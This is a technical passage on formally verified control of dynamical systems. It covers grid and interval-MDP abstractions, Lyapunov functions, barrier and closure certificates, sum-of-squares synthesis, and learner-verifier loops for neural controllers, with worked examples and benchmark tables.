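The weaker actuator can keep x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, but the search may miss this, depending on the grid. It finds exactly this set with four cells of width 0.5 but nothing with five cells of width 0.4. On the five-cell grid, the first round removes the outer cells and the second removes [0.2, 0.6] and its mirror image. The last cell, [−0.2, 0.2], fails because its set of next states is 0.68 wide whatever the input, too wide to fit in the cell.

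The finite model contains trajectories that the plant does not have, because at each tick it allows the state to be anywhere in the current cell, even if the previous state and input rule out most of that cell. The controller also has to use the same input for the whole cell. Like the restrictions in CESAR, these simplifications are sound, but they can turn a game that the controller would win into one that it loses.

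The example also shows that smaller cells do not always help. They cannot make the result worse if they subdivide the old cells, because each new cell can reuse the input of the cell it came from.

### Interval Markov decision processes

If the disturbance is random and unbounded, as with normally distributed noise, the system can move from any cell to any other or leave the safe set, so the finite model needs probabilities. A Markov decision process (MDP) specifies the probability of each successor for every state and input. But the probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the state lies, so an interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound on each probability instead.

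Suppose d₂ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The mean of the next state from [0.9, 1.0] with the input −0.3 lies between 0.73 and 0.95, depending on x₁ and x₂. The finite model records the interval [0.08, 0.68] for the chance of landing in [0.8, 0.9], with the minimum when the mean is 0.73 and the maximum when the mean is at the centre of that cell. The chance of leaving the safe set is between almost zero and 0.16. Other plants need numerical optimisation over the cell to find the bounds. An optimiser that stops at a local optimum can return an interval that is too narrow, which makes the final guarantee unsound.

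Robust value iteration computes the guarantee. Set V₀ = 1 for safe cells and keep V = 0 outside the safe set. Then, for each safe cell q,

Vₖ₊₁(q) = max over u of min over p of Σ p(q′)Vₖ(q′),

where p ranges over all the probability distributions that fit the intervals. The minimum is easy to compute. Suppose an input can lead to a cell worth 0.9 with probability between 0.5 and 0.8, to a cell worth 0.6 with probability between 0.1 and 0.4, or out of the safe set with probability up to 0.2. The lower bounds add up to 0.6. The worst case gives the remaining 0.4 to the least valuable outcomes first: 0.2 to leaving the safe set and 0.2 to the cell worth 0.6. The result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.63, while the most favourable allocation gives 0.84.

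The minimum over p ranges over a set that includes the true probabilities from every state in the cell, so by induction V_N(q) is a lower bound on the probability that the plant stays safe for N ticks from anywhere in q. Repeating the iteration for the same controller with a maximum over p gives an upper bound, and the gap between the two bounds measures how much precision the abstraction has lost.

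Part of the loss arises because the worst case can combine bounds that no single state attains together. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) tightens the model by also bounding the probability of landing in clusters of cells, which may overlap. In a second version, each cluster has a fixed probability and the worst case varies only within the cluster, so linear programming is unnecessary. This version balances tightness, memory and time well in the paper's benchmarks. The intervals become wider still when they are computed from samples and a bound on how fast f can change. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the boxes can then grow until they include transitions that never occur in the data, which leaves some lower bounds at zero.

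Ten Voorde (2024), in *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, applies the method to a plant with learned dynamics. Neural networks model how the cart and pendulum move under each of three stabilising controllers, and the CROWN algorithm bounds each network's output over a cell. The synthesised policy switches between the three controllers. The proof covers the networks, while the evidence that it carries over to the cart is experimental and includes a comparison of three pairs of trajectories.

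### How the cost grows

With 20 cells per axis, two state variables need 400 cells, six need 64 million and ten need about 10¹³. Storing one bit per cell in ten dimensions takes 1.3 terabytes. The transitions take up more space than the cells. If a box spans four cells along each axis, it overlaps 4,096 cells in six dimensions, and the program has to compute a box for every cell and input. Some tools save memory by recomputing transitions whenever they need them, which takes longer. Salamati instead trains neural networks to predict the sets of successors and predecessors, so that the full transition system never has to be in memory.

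*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents results from an annual competition for tools that handle stochastic models. In the table below, the vehicles must reach a target, and the three-variable vehicle must also avoid an obstacle on the way. The building controllers must keep temperatures within 0.5 °C of 20 °C for six time steps. The times include constructing the abstraction and synthesising the controller.

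| Tool | Plant | State variables | Cells | Time | Best proved probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPaCT | vehicle | 3 | 7,938 | 52 minutes | not reported |
| IntervalMDP.jl | building, two zones | 4 | 1,225 | 0.13 seconds | 8.1% |
| IntervalMDP.jl | building, one zone | 7 | 4.9 million | 1.8 hours | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| IntervalMDP.jl | vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 30 hours | 0 |
| SySCoRe | building, one zone | 7, reduced to 2 | 9 million | 71 seconds | 97.3% |

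The tools ran on ordinary computers: IMPaCT on an Intel i9-12900, IntervalMDP.jl on an i7-6700K with 16 GB of memory, and SySCoRe on a 2.3 GHz quad-core i5 with 16 GB. The number of cells is a poor guide to running time. For example, the three-variable vehicle has fewer than 8,000 cells, but with 30 inputs it has up to 238,000 cell-input pairs, each with thousands of possible successors.

The two seven-variable runs with IntervalMDP.jl finished, but their guarantees are uninformative. For the building, the lower bound is practically zero and the upper bound practically one, so the calculation barely narrows down the probability of success. For the vehicle, no cell fits entirely inside the target, so the finite model can never confirm an arrival, and 30 hours of computation gave a lower bound of zero. A claim that a tool can handle seven dimensions therefore means little without the bound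 it obtained.

### Finer cells only where they matter

An adaptive grid splits only the cells that could change the result. In a six-dimensional grid of 64 million cells, halving the width of every cell gives 4.1 billion cells, while halving only those in the outermost layer on one side gives 266 million. The saving depends on the plant, and the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even if only the cells along the boundary of the invariant set need to be small, that boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space, so the number of cells along it grows almost as fast.

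### Reduced-order models

A reduced-order model has fewer state variables than the plant. Its state is still continuous, so it also needs a grid, but a much smaller one. After synthesis, an interface function converts the controller's inputs for the reduced model into inputs for the plant. For a stochastic plant, the proof must also show that the outputs of the plant and the reduced model stay within ε of each other, except with probability at most δ per tick. The synthesis then shrinks the safe set by ε and subtracts the effect of δ from the probability of success.

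SySCoRe reduced the four-variable building model, in which it had to control only one zone, to two variables. Its two allowances for ε, 0.1 and 0.022, shrink the permitted deviation from 0.5 °C to about 0.38 °C. Its δ was 0.0054, and losing that much probability at each of five ticks leaves 0.973, which matches the tool's best probability.

In the seven-variable case, the bound was 97.3 per cent with the reduction and useless without it. The comparison with IntervalMDP.jl is not strictly like for like because, as Abate and colleagues note, there is confusion over which equations the tools use for this building. The benchmark also favours reduction, since its specification concerns a single temperature. If a specification depended strongly on all seven variables, a two-variable model could not track the plant closely enough. Longer specifications also take more computing time. When the automaton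 that tracks progress on the specification grew from 8 states to 12, the time rose from 71 seconds to 777, an outlier that needs investigation, according to the report.

### Splitting discrete problems

Splitting a system into parts, for example by building the abstraction component by component, can save more than shrinking its grid. Salamati splits control problems for several vehicles or robots between two levels. A fast planner computes a joint route while ignoring disturbances, and a separate grid-based controller for each agent then keeps that agent close to its part of the route despite the disturbances, so no grid has to cover all the agents' states jointly.

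For discrete-event systems, *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* splits the synthesis itself. GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, is a class of specifications of the form "if certain events keep happening for ever, then certain goals keep being achieved for ever". The usual approach combines all the components into one automaton and so has to deal with every joint state. The compositional method works through them in groups:

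1. It combines a few components and restricts the specification to their events.
2. It computes a safe controller that avoids every state from which the restricted goal is out of reach. At this stage, it treats uncontrollable events shared with other components as controllable, since those components may prevent them.
3. It puts those shared events back as transitions to a deadlock, so that a later controller has to make sure they never happen there.
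4. It merges states that differ only in events local to the group, returns the smaller automaton to the collection and repeats the process.

The last round produces a controller that achieves the goals and runs in parallel with all the safe controllers from earlier rounds. The earlier rounds enforce only safety because a liveness goal has no most permissive controller. A controller may postpone the goal any finite number of times, but no finite automaton can allow every finite delay while forbidding endless delay.

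With the same synthesis engine, the compositional method solved problems up to 1,000 times larger than the usual approach could. The gain depends on how many events are local to each group. If the components share nearly all their events, there is little to merge, and the last round has to be solved on almost the full system. Merging can also create endless loops of uncontrollable events that the original system does not have, so synthesis in later rounds has to rely on the assumption that such loops eventually end. The current version of the paper corrects errors in the 2025 conference version.

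## Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A grid represents an invariant set as a list of cells, which becomes too long to store beyond a handful of state variables. A certificate represents the set with a formula instead. It is a function that assigns one number to each state. Finding a suitable function is the hard part, but if its values satisfy a few inequalities, then every trajectory meets the specification, and there is no need to compute the trajectories.

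### Lyapunov functions

The oldest certificates, which Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892, prove stability. Take a closed loop x⁺ = f(x) with an equilibrium at zero. In its simplest form, a Lyapunov function is a continuous function V for which some a > 0 and ρ < 1 satisfy, at every state x,

V(x) ≥ a‖x‖²

V(f(x)) ≤ ρV(x).

After k ticks, V is at most ρᵏV(x(0)), so ‖x(k)‖² is at most ρᵏV(x(0))/a, which shrinks to zero as k grows. In a mechanical system with friction, V is often the energy. *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) describes the traditional method as constructing such functions by hand, from intuition and the physics of the plant.

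In the small plant from the first section, the input u₂ = −1.2x₂ cancels the growth of the fast unit. Without disturbances, this leaves x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + 0.05x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.05x₁. With V = x₁² + x₂², the decrease per tick is

V(x) − V(x⁺) = 0.1875x₁² − 0.09x₁x₂ + 0.9975x₂² = 0.1875(x₁ − 0.24x₂)² + 0.9867x₂²,

which is positive unless both deviations are zero. V falls by at least 18 per cent per tick. The proof holds inside the disc V ≤ 0.0625, where |x₂| ≤ 0.25 and the input respects its limit of 0.3, and the state cannot leave the disc because V only falls.

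The argument fails at the equilibrium, because V is zero there and any disturbance that moves the state increases V. If disturbances persist, engineers can therefore prove only that the state ends up near the equilibrium.

### Barrier certificates

Safety does not require the state to approach anything, so the function has less to do. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie proposed barrier certificates for this purpose in 2004. Given initial states X₀ and unsafe states Xᵤ, a barrier certificate is a function B with two thresholds η < γ such that

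- B(x) ≤ η for every x in X₀;
- B(x) ≥ γ for every x in Xᵤ;
- at every state x, some input u gives B(f(x, u)) ≤ B(x).

If the controller picks such an input at each tick, then B(x(k)) ≤ B(x(k−1)) ≤ … ≤ B(x(0)) ≤ η < γ, so the state is never unsafe. With disturbances, the same input must satisfy the last inequality for every d in D. In continuous time, the rate of change of B must not be positive. The expression v² + 2bx from the braking-car proof is a barrier certificate of this kind, since its rate of change is zero. In a hybrid system, B must not rise at a switch either, and each mode may have its own function.

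These conditions make every set {B ≤ r} with r < γ invariant, although safety needs only one such set. *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) uses a weaker definition, in which B must be at most zero on initial states, positive on unsafe states, and at most zero at the next tick whenever it is at most zero now. This lets B rise inside the invariant set. The stricter version is popular because optimisation software handles a plain inequality more easily than an "if … then" condition.

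Samari and colleagues also give a time-limited guarantee, which allows B to rise by up to c per tick and holds for T ticks if η + cT < γ.

### A certificate for the unstable unit

The fast unit follows x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.05x₁ + u₂ + d₂. Assume again that |x₁| ≤ 1, so the store and the disturbance together shift x₂ by at most 0.1 per tick. The controller applies u₂ = −1.2x₂, clipped to ±0.3. Let B = max(|x₂|, 0.1).

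If |x₂| ≤ 0.25, the input cancels 1.2x₂ and only the shift remains, so |x₂⁺| ≤ 0.1 and B takes its lowest value, 0.1.

If 0.25 < |x₂| ≤ 1, the input is at its limit and

|x₂⁺| ≤ 1.2|x₂| − 0.3 + 0.1 = |x₂| − 0.2(1 − |x₂|) ≤ |x₂|.

So B never increases on |x₂| ≤ 1. Since B exceeds 1 on the unsafe states, we can take γ = 1 and any η with 0.1 ≤ η < 1. The floor of 0.1 is necessary because if B were |x₂|, a disturbance at x₂ = 0 would raise B above zero.

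At |x₂| = 1, counteracting growth and the worst-case shift takes the actuator's full 0.3. For an actuator limit U, the full limit is needed at |x₂| = 5(U − 0.1), which is the edge of the largest invariant set. The edge is at 0.5 for U = 0.2, as before, and at 1.5 for U = 0.4. Below U = 0.12 there is no invariant set, because the shift alone spreads the state over ±0.1. The edge does not depend on the specification, so even if the specification were relaxed to |x₂| ≤ 2, no controller with U = 0.3 could guarantee it from a start at 1.1. That would require a stronger actuator or a smaller disturbance.

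### Control barrier functions

Barrier certificates for plants with inputs also go by the name "control barrier certificates", which is easily confused with "control barrier functions". For a control barrier function, the engineer starts from a safe set and describes it by a function h that is at least zero inside and negative outside. The function qualifies if, for some α between 0 and 1, every safe state has an input with

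h(f(x, u)) ≥ αh(x).

The margin h may shrink from tick to tick but cannot become negative, so the safe set is invariant. A barrier certificate usually comes with one controller, computed in advance, whereas a control barrier function determines a range of permitted inputs at each state. An online optimisation can then choose the permitted input closest to another controller's output.

For the unstable unit, suppose h = 1 − |x₂| and x₂ = 0.5. With α = 0.8, the next value of h must be at least 0.4, so |x₂⁺| ≤ 0.6, which requires u₂ ≤ −0.1 in the worst case. The barrier certificate above would require u₂ ≤ −0.2. With α = 0, every input within the actuator limit is allowed. A small α allows more inputs but lets the state approach the boundary faster.

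A function that defines a safe set is not necessarily a control barrier function. With an actuator limit of 0.2, h = 1 − |x₂| is not one, because in the worst case x₂ goes from 1 to at least 1.1 whatever the input. The online optimisation would therefore have no solution at x₂ = 1.

### Random disturbances

If the disturbance is normally distributed, B can rise by any amount at any tick, and the inequality can hold only on average. In the stochastic form, B must be nonnegative, the two thresholds stay as they were, and at every state outside Xᵤ some input must give

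E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x) + c.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T ticks is then at most (η + cT)/γ.

The proof uses M(k) = B(x(k)) + c(T − k). The second term falls by c per tick, which offsets the permitted rise in B, so M is a supermartingale and its expected value never increases. Suppose each run stops when it reaches an unsafe state or at tick T, whichever comes first. The expected value of M when a run stops is at most its initial value, η + cT. If a fraction p of the runs stops at an unsafe state, M is at least γ in those runs and at least zero in the others, so its expected value is at least pγ. Hence pγ ≤ η + cT. B must be nonnegative because very negative values in the safe runs could otherwise offset the large values in the unsafe runs, and p could exceed this bound.

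With η = 0.01, γ = 1, c = 0.0001 and T = 1,000 ticks, the bound is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. The c term contributes 0.1 of this and grows with T, so at 9,900 ticks the bound reaches 1 and is useless. With c = 0, the bound would stay at 0.01 for unlimited time, but Samari and colleagues note that requiring c = 0 is restrictive and that some systems have no certificate that satisfies it.

They also give a tighter bound when B tends to shrink, with E[B(x⁺)] ≤ κB(x) + c for some κ < 1. If γ ≥ c/(1 − κ), the probability is at most 1 − (1 − η/γ)(1 − c/γ)ᵀ. For the same numbers, the bound is 0.104 after 1,000 ticks and 0.64 after 10,000.

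### k-inductive certificates

The rule that B must never rise excludes many natural functions. One example is B = max(|y|, |z|) for the system y⁺ = 2z, z⁺ = 0.4y. From y = 0 and z = 0.4, B doubles to 0.8 on the first tick and drops to 0.32 on the second. Every two ticks multiply both variables by 0.8, so B falls over that interval from every state except zero.

A k-inductive barrier certificate allows such temporary rises. B may rise by up to c in one tick but must be no higher after k ticks than before them, and the thresholds must satisfy η + (k − 1)c < γ. At ticks 0, k, 2k, …, B is at most η. Between those ticks it can rise at most k − 1 times, so it always stays below γ. In the example, suppose |y| and |z| start at no more than 0.4 and |y| ≥ 1 is unsafe. On the region |y| ≤ 1.25, |z| ≤ 0.5, which the state never leaves, k = 2 and c = 0.5 work, since 0.4 + 0.5 < 1.

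But a plain barrier certificate, max(|y|, 2|z|), would have worked too. Every safe closed loop has a plain barrier certificate, the function that is 0 on all states reachable from X₀ and 1 everywhere else, but usually nobody can write this function down. With k-induction, a simpler function may be enough, which matters because programs search only among functions of a chosen form, the template. However, the conditions then involve the dynamics applied k times. If f is a cubic polynomial, applying it for three ticks gives a polynomial of degree 27.

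For random disturbances and γ = 1, a k-inductive certificate bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state by kη + k(k − 1)c/2. With η = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and k = 10, the bound is 0.1045 for unlimited time, slightly less than the plain certificate's bound for 1,000 ticks.

Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, split the barrier conditions among several functions. The first function, B₀, must be small on the initial states. The expected value of each later function at the next time step must be at most a constant times the current value of the function before it, and only the last function is required never to increase in expectation. They call this an interpolation-inspired certificate and combine it with k-induction. Their test system is x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.05w, where w is standard normal noise,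 the initial states are [2, 2.3] and the unsafe states are [1.6, 1.9].

| Certificate | Proved probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| One polynomial, degree 3 | at least 0.006 |
| One polynomial, degree 6 | at least 0.108 |
| One polynomial, degree 10 | at least 0.389 |
| Two polynomials, degree 3 | at least 0.141 |
| Three polynomials, degree 3 | at least 0.27 |
| Three polynomials, degree 3, with k = 2 | at least 0.395 |

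The true probability is practically 1, because at the first tick the state jumps over the unsafe interval to a mean of at most 1.15, nine standard deviations below 1.6. The bounds are weak because B has to rise steeply between x = 2 and x = 1.9 and be low again around x = 1, and low-degree polynomials cannot bend that sharply. Using k-induction does not always fix this, since Oumer and colleagues found no cubic certificate with k-induction alone for k up to 4.

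### Closure certificates

Some specifications allow the plant to enter a region as long as it eventually stays out. A barrier certificate is awkward here, because it shows that the state never enters the region at all. Murali and colleagues use a function R(x, y) of two states that must be nonnegative whenever the closed loop can get from x to y. Two conditions ensure this:

- R(x, f(x)) ≥ 0;
- if R(f(x), y) ≥ 0, then R(x, y) ≥ 0.

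The first condition covers one tick and the second extends this by one more tick, so by induction they cover every later state. Safety then follows if some ξ > 0 satisfies R(x, y) ≤ −ξ whenever x is an initial state and y is an unsafe state.

To prove that the plant visits a region F only finitely often, R must have an upper bound and satisfy R(x₀, y′) ≤ R(x₀, y) − ξ for every initial state x₀ and all states y and y′ in F with R(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and R(y, y′) ≥ 0. Each return to F therefore lowers R(x₀, ·) by at least ξ. Since R cannot be negative on states the plant reaches, the returns must end.

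The slow store without outside influence, x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁, is an example. Its state starts between 0 and 1, and F is the range from 0.5 to 1. If R(x, y) = y when y ≤ 0.9x and R(x, y) = −1 otherwise, all the conditions hold with ξ = 0.05. R is at most 0.9 on the first visit to F after the start and falls by at least 0.05 on each later one, so there are at most 19 visits after the start. The real maximum is six. A barrier certificate cannot prove that the state stays out of F, because some initial states lie in F.

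The same argument handles any LTL formula. A program builds an automaton that accepts exactly the trajectories that violate the formula. These trajectories visit the automaton's accepting states infinitely often, and R shows that the closed loop visits those states only finitely often. Earlier methods used barrier certificates to show that the accepting states are never reached, so they fail on a plant that satisfies the formula but passes through an accepting state once.

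Closure certificates can also be simpler than barrier certificates for proving safety. In one of Murali's examples, the initial states are 1, 3 and 5, the unsafe states are 2 and 4, and every state moves to 0. A polynomial barrier certificate B would have to change sign four times between 1 and 5, so its degree must be at least 4, while the linear closure certificate R(x, y) = −y is enough. Every barrier certificate yields a closure certificate, but the general construction jumps between two values, so the result may not be a polynomial.

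*Control Closure Certificates* (2025) extends closure certificates from verification to synthesis, with controllers that make a system visit a set infinitely often or only finitely often. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) uses several functions when no single function in the template works. These functions cover transitions over one tick first, then two, and so on.

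### Synthesis by sums of squares

All these conditions require some function to be nonnegative on a set. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard for polynomials of degree four or more. Looking for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares is much easier. The Lyapunov proof above uses such a sum to show that the decrease is never negative.

Let z(x) be the list of all monomials up to degree d. A polynomial p of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly if p = zᵀQz for a symmetric matrix Q without negative eigenvalues. For the Lyapunov example, z = (x₁, x₂) and

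Q = [0.1875, −0.045; −0.045, 0.9975].

Comparing coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in the entries of Q. Finding a Q that satisfies these equations and has no negative eigenvalues is a semidefinite program, for which good solvers exist. To prove B ≥ γ only where g(x) ≥ 0, it is enough to find another sum of squares λ(x) such that B − γ − λg is also a sum of squares. Then B − γ ≥ λg everywhere, and λg ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0, so B ≥ γ there.

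If the controller is fixed, the solver finds the coefficients of B and λ together. If the controller's coefficients are also unknown, they multiply those of B, and the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. A common workaround is to fix the controller and solve for B, then fix B and improve the controller, but this can stop making progress before it finds a solution.

Q has one row for each monomial. With ten state variables and degree 4, it has 66 rows, far fewer than the 10¹³ cells of the grid. But the condition that B must not rise contains B(f(x)), which has degree 12 if B has degree 4 and f has degree 3. Q then has 8,008 rows and about 32 million different entries. Samari and colleagues write that sum-of-squares methods can rarely handle more than 10 state variables, which they call well known and do not measure. Semidefinite programs in general can handle a few hundred state variables,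 for example when the plant is linear and the certificate quadratic, so that Q needs only one row per variable. A closure certificate doubles the number of variables, which increases the 66 rows to 231.

The method also requires polynomial dynamics, so it cannot handle a plant with a neural network or a sine in its equations unless someone replaces that part with a polynomial and an error bound. Rounding is another problem, because the solver satisfies the equations only approximately. Edwards and colleagues call numerical synthesis of this kind "numerically sensitive and generally unsound". They favour checking the candidate with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over real numbers has a solution. If the solver finds a state that violates a condition, the search adds it to its data and proposes a new candidate, which may also be a neural network. This loop may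 never end, and checking can take far longer than searching. Oumer and colleagues cite a case in which the search took about two minutes, but the SMT solver reached its six-hour time limit.

### When the search finds no certificate

The unstable unit with an actuator limit of 0.3 is safe, but a search for a polynomial barrier certificate can still fail at every degree. Suppose a program looks for a polynomial B in x₂ that never rises. From the safe state where B is lowest, the shift of ±0.1 spreads the possible next states over an interval of width 0.2, whatever the input, and B must be no higher than its minimum on this whole interval. B is therefore constant there, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it cannot separate safe states from unsafe ones. Under the weaker definition, which lets B rise inside the invariant set, B = x₂² − 1 works.

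A search can also fail because the controller was poorly chosen or because the right polynomial is nonnegative but not a sum of squares. The standard example is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. Showing that no controller can succeed requires finding a winning strategy for the disturbance, as in CESAR's optimality tests.

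## Neural controllers and neural certificates

Some certificates need sharper bends than a low-degree polynomial can produce, and raising the degree makes the search computationally demanding. Neural networks are an alternative template because they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and the controller can be a network too. A network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Common choices for this function are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error measured on examples.

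### Why passing simulation is not enough

Suppose a trained controller has to keep the fast unit of the small plant within |x₂| ≤ 1 from every start with |x₂| ≤ 0.9. It works well except when x₂ is between 0.899 and 0.9, where its output is zero. From a start in this interval, x₂ moves to about 1.08 even without a disturbance. Only one start in 1,800 lies in the interval, so 1,000 simulations from random starts have a 57 per cent chance of missing the fault. Longer simulations do not help, because from any other start the controller moves the state inwards and x₂ never enters the interval.

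A certificate can rule out such faults without explaining how the network works. Take B = max(|x₂|, 0.2), and assume as before that the store and the disturbance together shift x₂ by at most 0.1 per tick. For x₂ between 0.2 and 1, B never rises exactly if the input satisfies

0.1 − 2.2x₂ ≤ u₂ ≤ −0.1 − 0.2x₂,

and for |x₂| ≤ 0.2 the condition is |1.2x₂ + u₂| ≤ 0.1. Negative states mirror positive ones. Any controller whose outputs stay within these limits is safe, whether it has two weights or two million. The faulty controller fails at 0.9, where the input must be −0.28 or less.

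The previous section used a floor of 0.1 in B instead of 0.2. With a floor of 0.1, the input would have to equal exactly −1.2x₂ near zero. A trained network will almost never achieve this, so neural controllers need certificates with some slack.

### The learner-verifier loop

Researchers usually find a controller and a matching certificate with the loop that Edwards and colleagues favour, in which a verifier returns violating states to the search. Here a learner does the search, training the controller and certificate on sampled states with a penalty wherever a sample violates one of the certificate's inequalities. The verifier covers the whole region, not just the samples, and the loop ends with a guarantee once the verifier proves that no violating state exists.

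For the fast unit, two rounds can be enough. B is as above, and the controller has a single weight k, so that u₂ = −kx₂, clipped to ±0.3. The samples are 0.6 and 0.9, and the learner proposes k = 0.5. Both samples pass because the input is at its limit of −0.3. The verifier then finds x₂ = 0.2, from which the worst case leads to 0.24, so B rises. Once this state is added to the data, k must be at least 0.7. The learner proposes 0.8, which leaves no violating state. The worst case now leads from |x₂| to at most 0.4|x₂| + 0.1 while the input is below its limit, and to at most 1.2|x₂| − 0.2 beyond that. Neither value exceeds B anywhere in the safe set.

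In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) calls the result a neural proof. It consists of a proof rule, which is the list of inequalities, and a network that satisfies them. The learner needs only samples, but the verifier uses the full model. Retraining to remove one violation can create another, so the loop may never end.

The loop can train a controller together with the certificate, as Edwards and colleagues do, so that the verifier has to consider only one input per state. It can also check that every state has a permitted input that satisfies the inequality, as a control barrier function requires. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) takes this second approach.

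The tool FOSSIL (2021) automated the loop for Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, and FOSSIL 2.0 followed in 2024. Researchers also extended the approach to random disturbances and longer tasks. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues split a task into reach-while-avoid steps and trained a policy and a certificate for each. If each of three steps succeeds with probability at least 0.95 from every state in which the previous one can end, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.857. Splitting the task keeps each training problem small, but each added step lowers the guaranteed probability of success.

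### What the verifiers check

An SMT solver proves the inequality by searching for a state that violates it and returning "unsatisfiable". Solvers such as Z3 do this exactly for polynomials, while dReal also handles sines, exponentials and tanh by dividing the region into boxes and bounding the formula on each. The search grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because more boxes are needed, and with the number of ReLU units, because each can be on or off. A network with 128 units has 2¹²⁸ on/off combinations, although most of them never occur.

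Exact ReLU analysis relies on a ReLU network being linear on each of finitely many pieces of the state space. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) checks only the pieces that touch the boundary of the invariant set and the joints between them, where the function has no gradient. A single layer of 64 units can have up to 2,081 pieces in two dimensions, 679,121 in four and about five billion in eight. The method does not apply to tanh networks, and if the plant is nonlinear, each piece still requires solving a small optimisation problem.

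Linear bound propagation gives up exactness to gain speed. On a small region, it encloses each unit's nonlinear function between two straight lines. For example, if the input y to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0 and 0.75(y + 1). Combining these bounds layer by layer encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the state. CROWN uses this technique, and ten Voorde used CROWN to build a finite model of the cart and pendulum.

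In continuous time, the certificate condition also includes the function's rate of change, which is its gradient multiplied by the plant's dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues therefore extend the bounds to gradients and enclose the dynamics with a Taylor expansion plus an error interval. They then use the bounds on the two factors to bound the product linearly. For example, if a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 3, then (a − 1)(b − 3) ≥ 0, so ab ≥ 3a + b − 3.

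The regions are simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so evaluating the lower bound at the n + 1 corners determines whether it satisfies the condition. If it does, the region is verified. If the upper bound violates the condition somewhere, the verifier has found a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the region along its longest edge and checks both halves, a procedure called branch-and-bound. A wider network increases the computation for each region without directly adding regions. The exponential growth comes from the dimension of the state space, since halving a region in all n directions produces 2ⁿ pieces.

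### The gap at the equilibrium

A Lyapunov function must decrease at every state except the equilibrium, where the decrease is exactly zero. Any method with a numerical tolerance has trouble near that point. In the Lyapunov example of the previous section, at a distance r from zero, V = x₁² + x₂² falls by about 0.185r² per tick in the least favourable direction. If dReal has a tolerance of δ = 0.001, it cannot distinguish this decrease from zero within a radius of about 0.07. It then returns "δ-sat", which means that a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution. This result neither proves nor refutes the original inequality. Branch-and-bound has a similar problem, because the region that contains the equilibrium usually keeps a slightly negative lower bound however often the program splits it.

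Many tools therefore leave out a small ball around the equilibrium. The remaining check shows that trajectories enter the ball, but not that they stay in it or converge to the equilibrium. Exact ReLU analysis of a barrier function avoids the problem by checking only the boundary. Vertovec and colleagues check that the rate of change of the function h is at least −αh for some α > 0. This condition holds strictly at an equilibrium inside the safe set, because the rate of change is zero there and h is positive.

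Such omissions affect published success rates. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) ran five existing synthesis methods on 51 plants, testing each method only on the plants it supports. Together, the methods verified 19 plants under their own conditions, which may exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium or accept a δ-sat answer. Only 11 of these results passed a check of the exact inequalities.

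### Certificate checking and reachability analysis

Reachability analysis, which Hellwig and colleagues used to compute control envelopes, can also enclose the states of a neural closed loop tick by tick. It needs no certificate, which makes it suitable for a manoeuvre of known length. Certificate checking covers only one tick, or one instant in continuous time, from every state in the region, and its result has no time limit.

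Errors in reachability analysis can also accumulate from tick to tick. If the fast unit starts with |x₂| ≤ 0.1 and uses the verified controller, k = 0.8, then |x₂| never exceeds 0.17. A crude reachability program that bounds the state and the network's output separately gets |u₂| ≤ 0.08 and therefore |x₂| ≤ 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.3 after one tick. Its bounds for the next two ticks are 0.7 and 1.24, so it cannot prove safety for even three ticks. The separate bounds ignore the fact that the input opposes the state, and each tick enlarges the previous error. Linear bounds retain most of this information, so good reachability tools do much better, but errors can still accumulate over long horizons. In a certificate check, a loose bound in one region only means that the program has to split that region.

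However, someone must first find the certificate, and the check must succeed even at states the plant never visits. A reachability program can also give a guarantee for unlimited time if it computes a set that lies entirely inside an earlier set from which the same calculation started, because the earlier set then traps the trajectories.

### Monotone plants

For monotone plants, training itself can produce the proof. A plant is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next tick. The small plant is monotone because none of the coefficients in its equations is negative. The controller with k = 0.8 preserves this property because it lowers the factor 1.2 only to 0.4, but k = 1.5 would make the factor −0.3 and the property would no longer hold.

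In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) consider unsafe sets in which increasing one or more variables of an unsafe state always gives another unsafe state. Examples are too many vehicles on a road and too much of a drug in the blood. They prove that a monotone plant is safe with respect to such a set if and only if it has a monotone barrier certificate, possibly one with a lookahead of several ticks.

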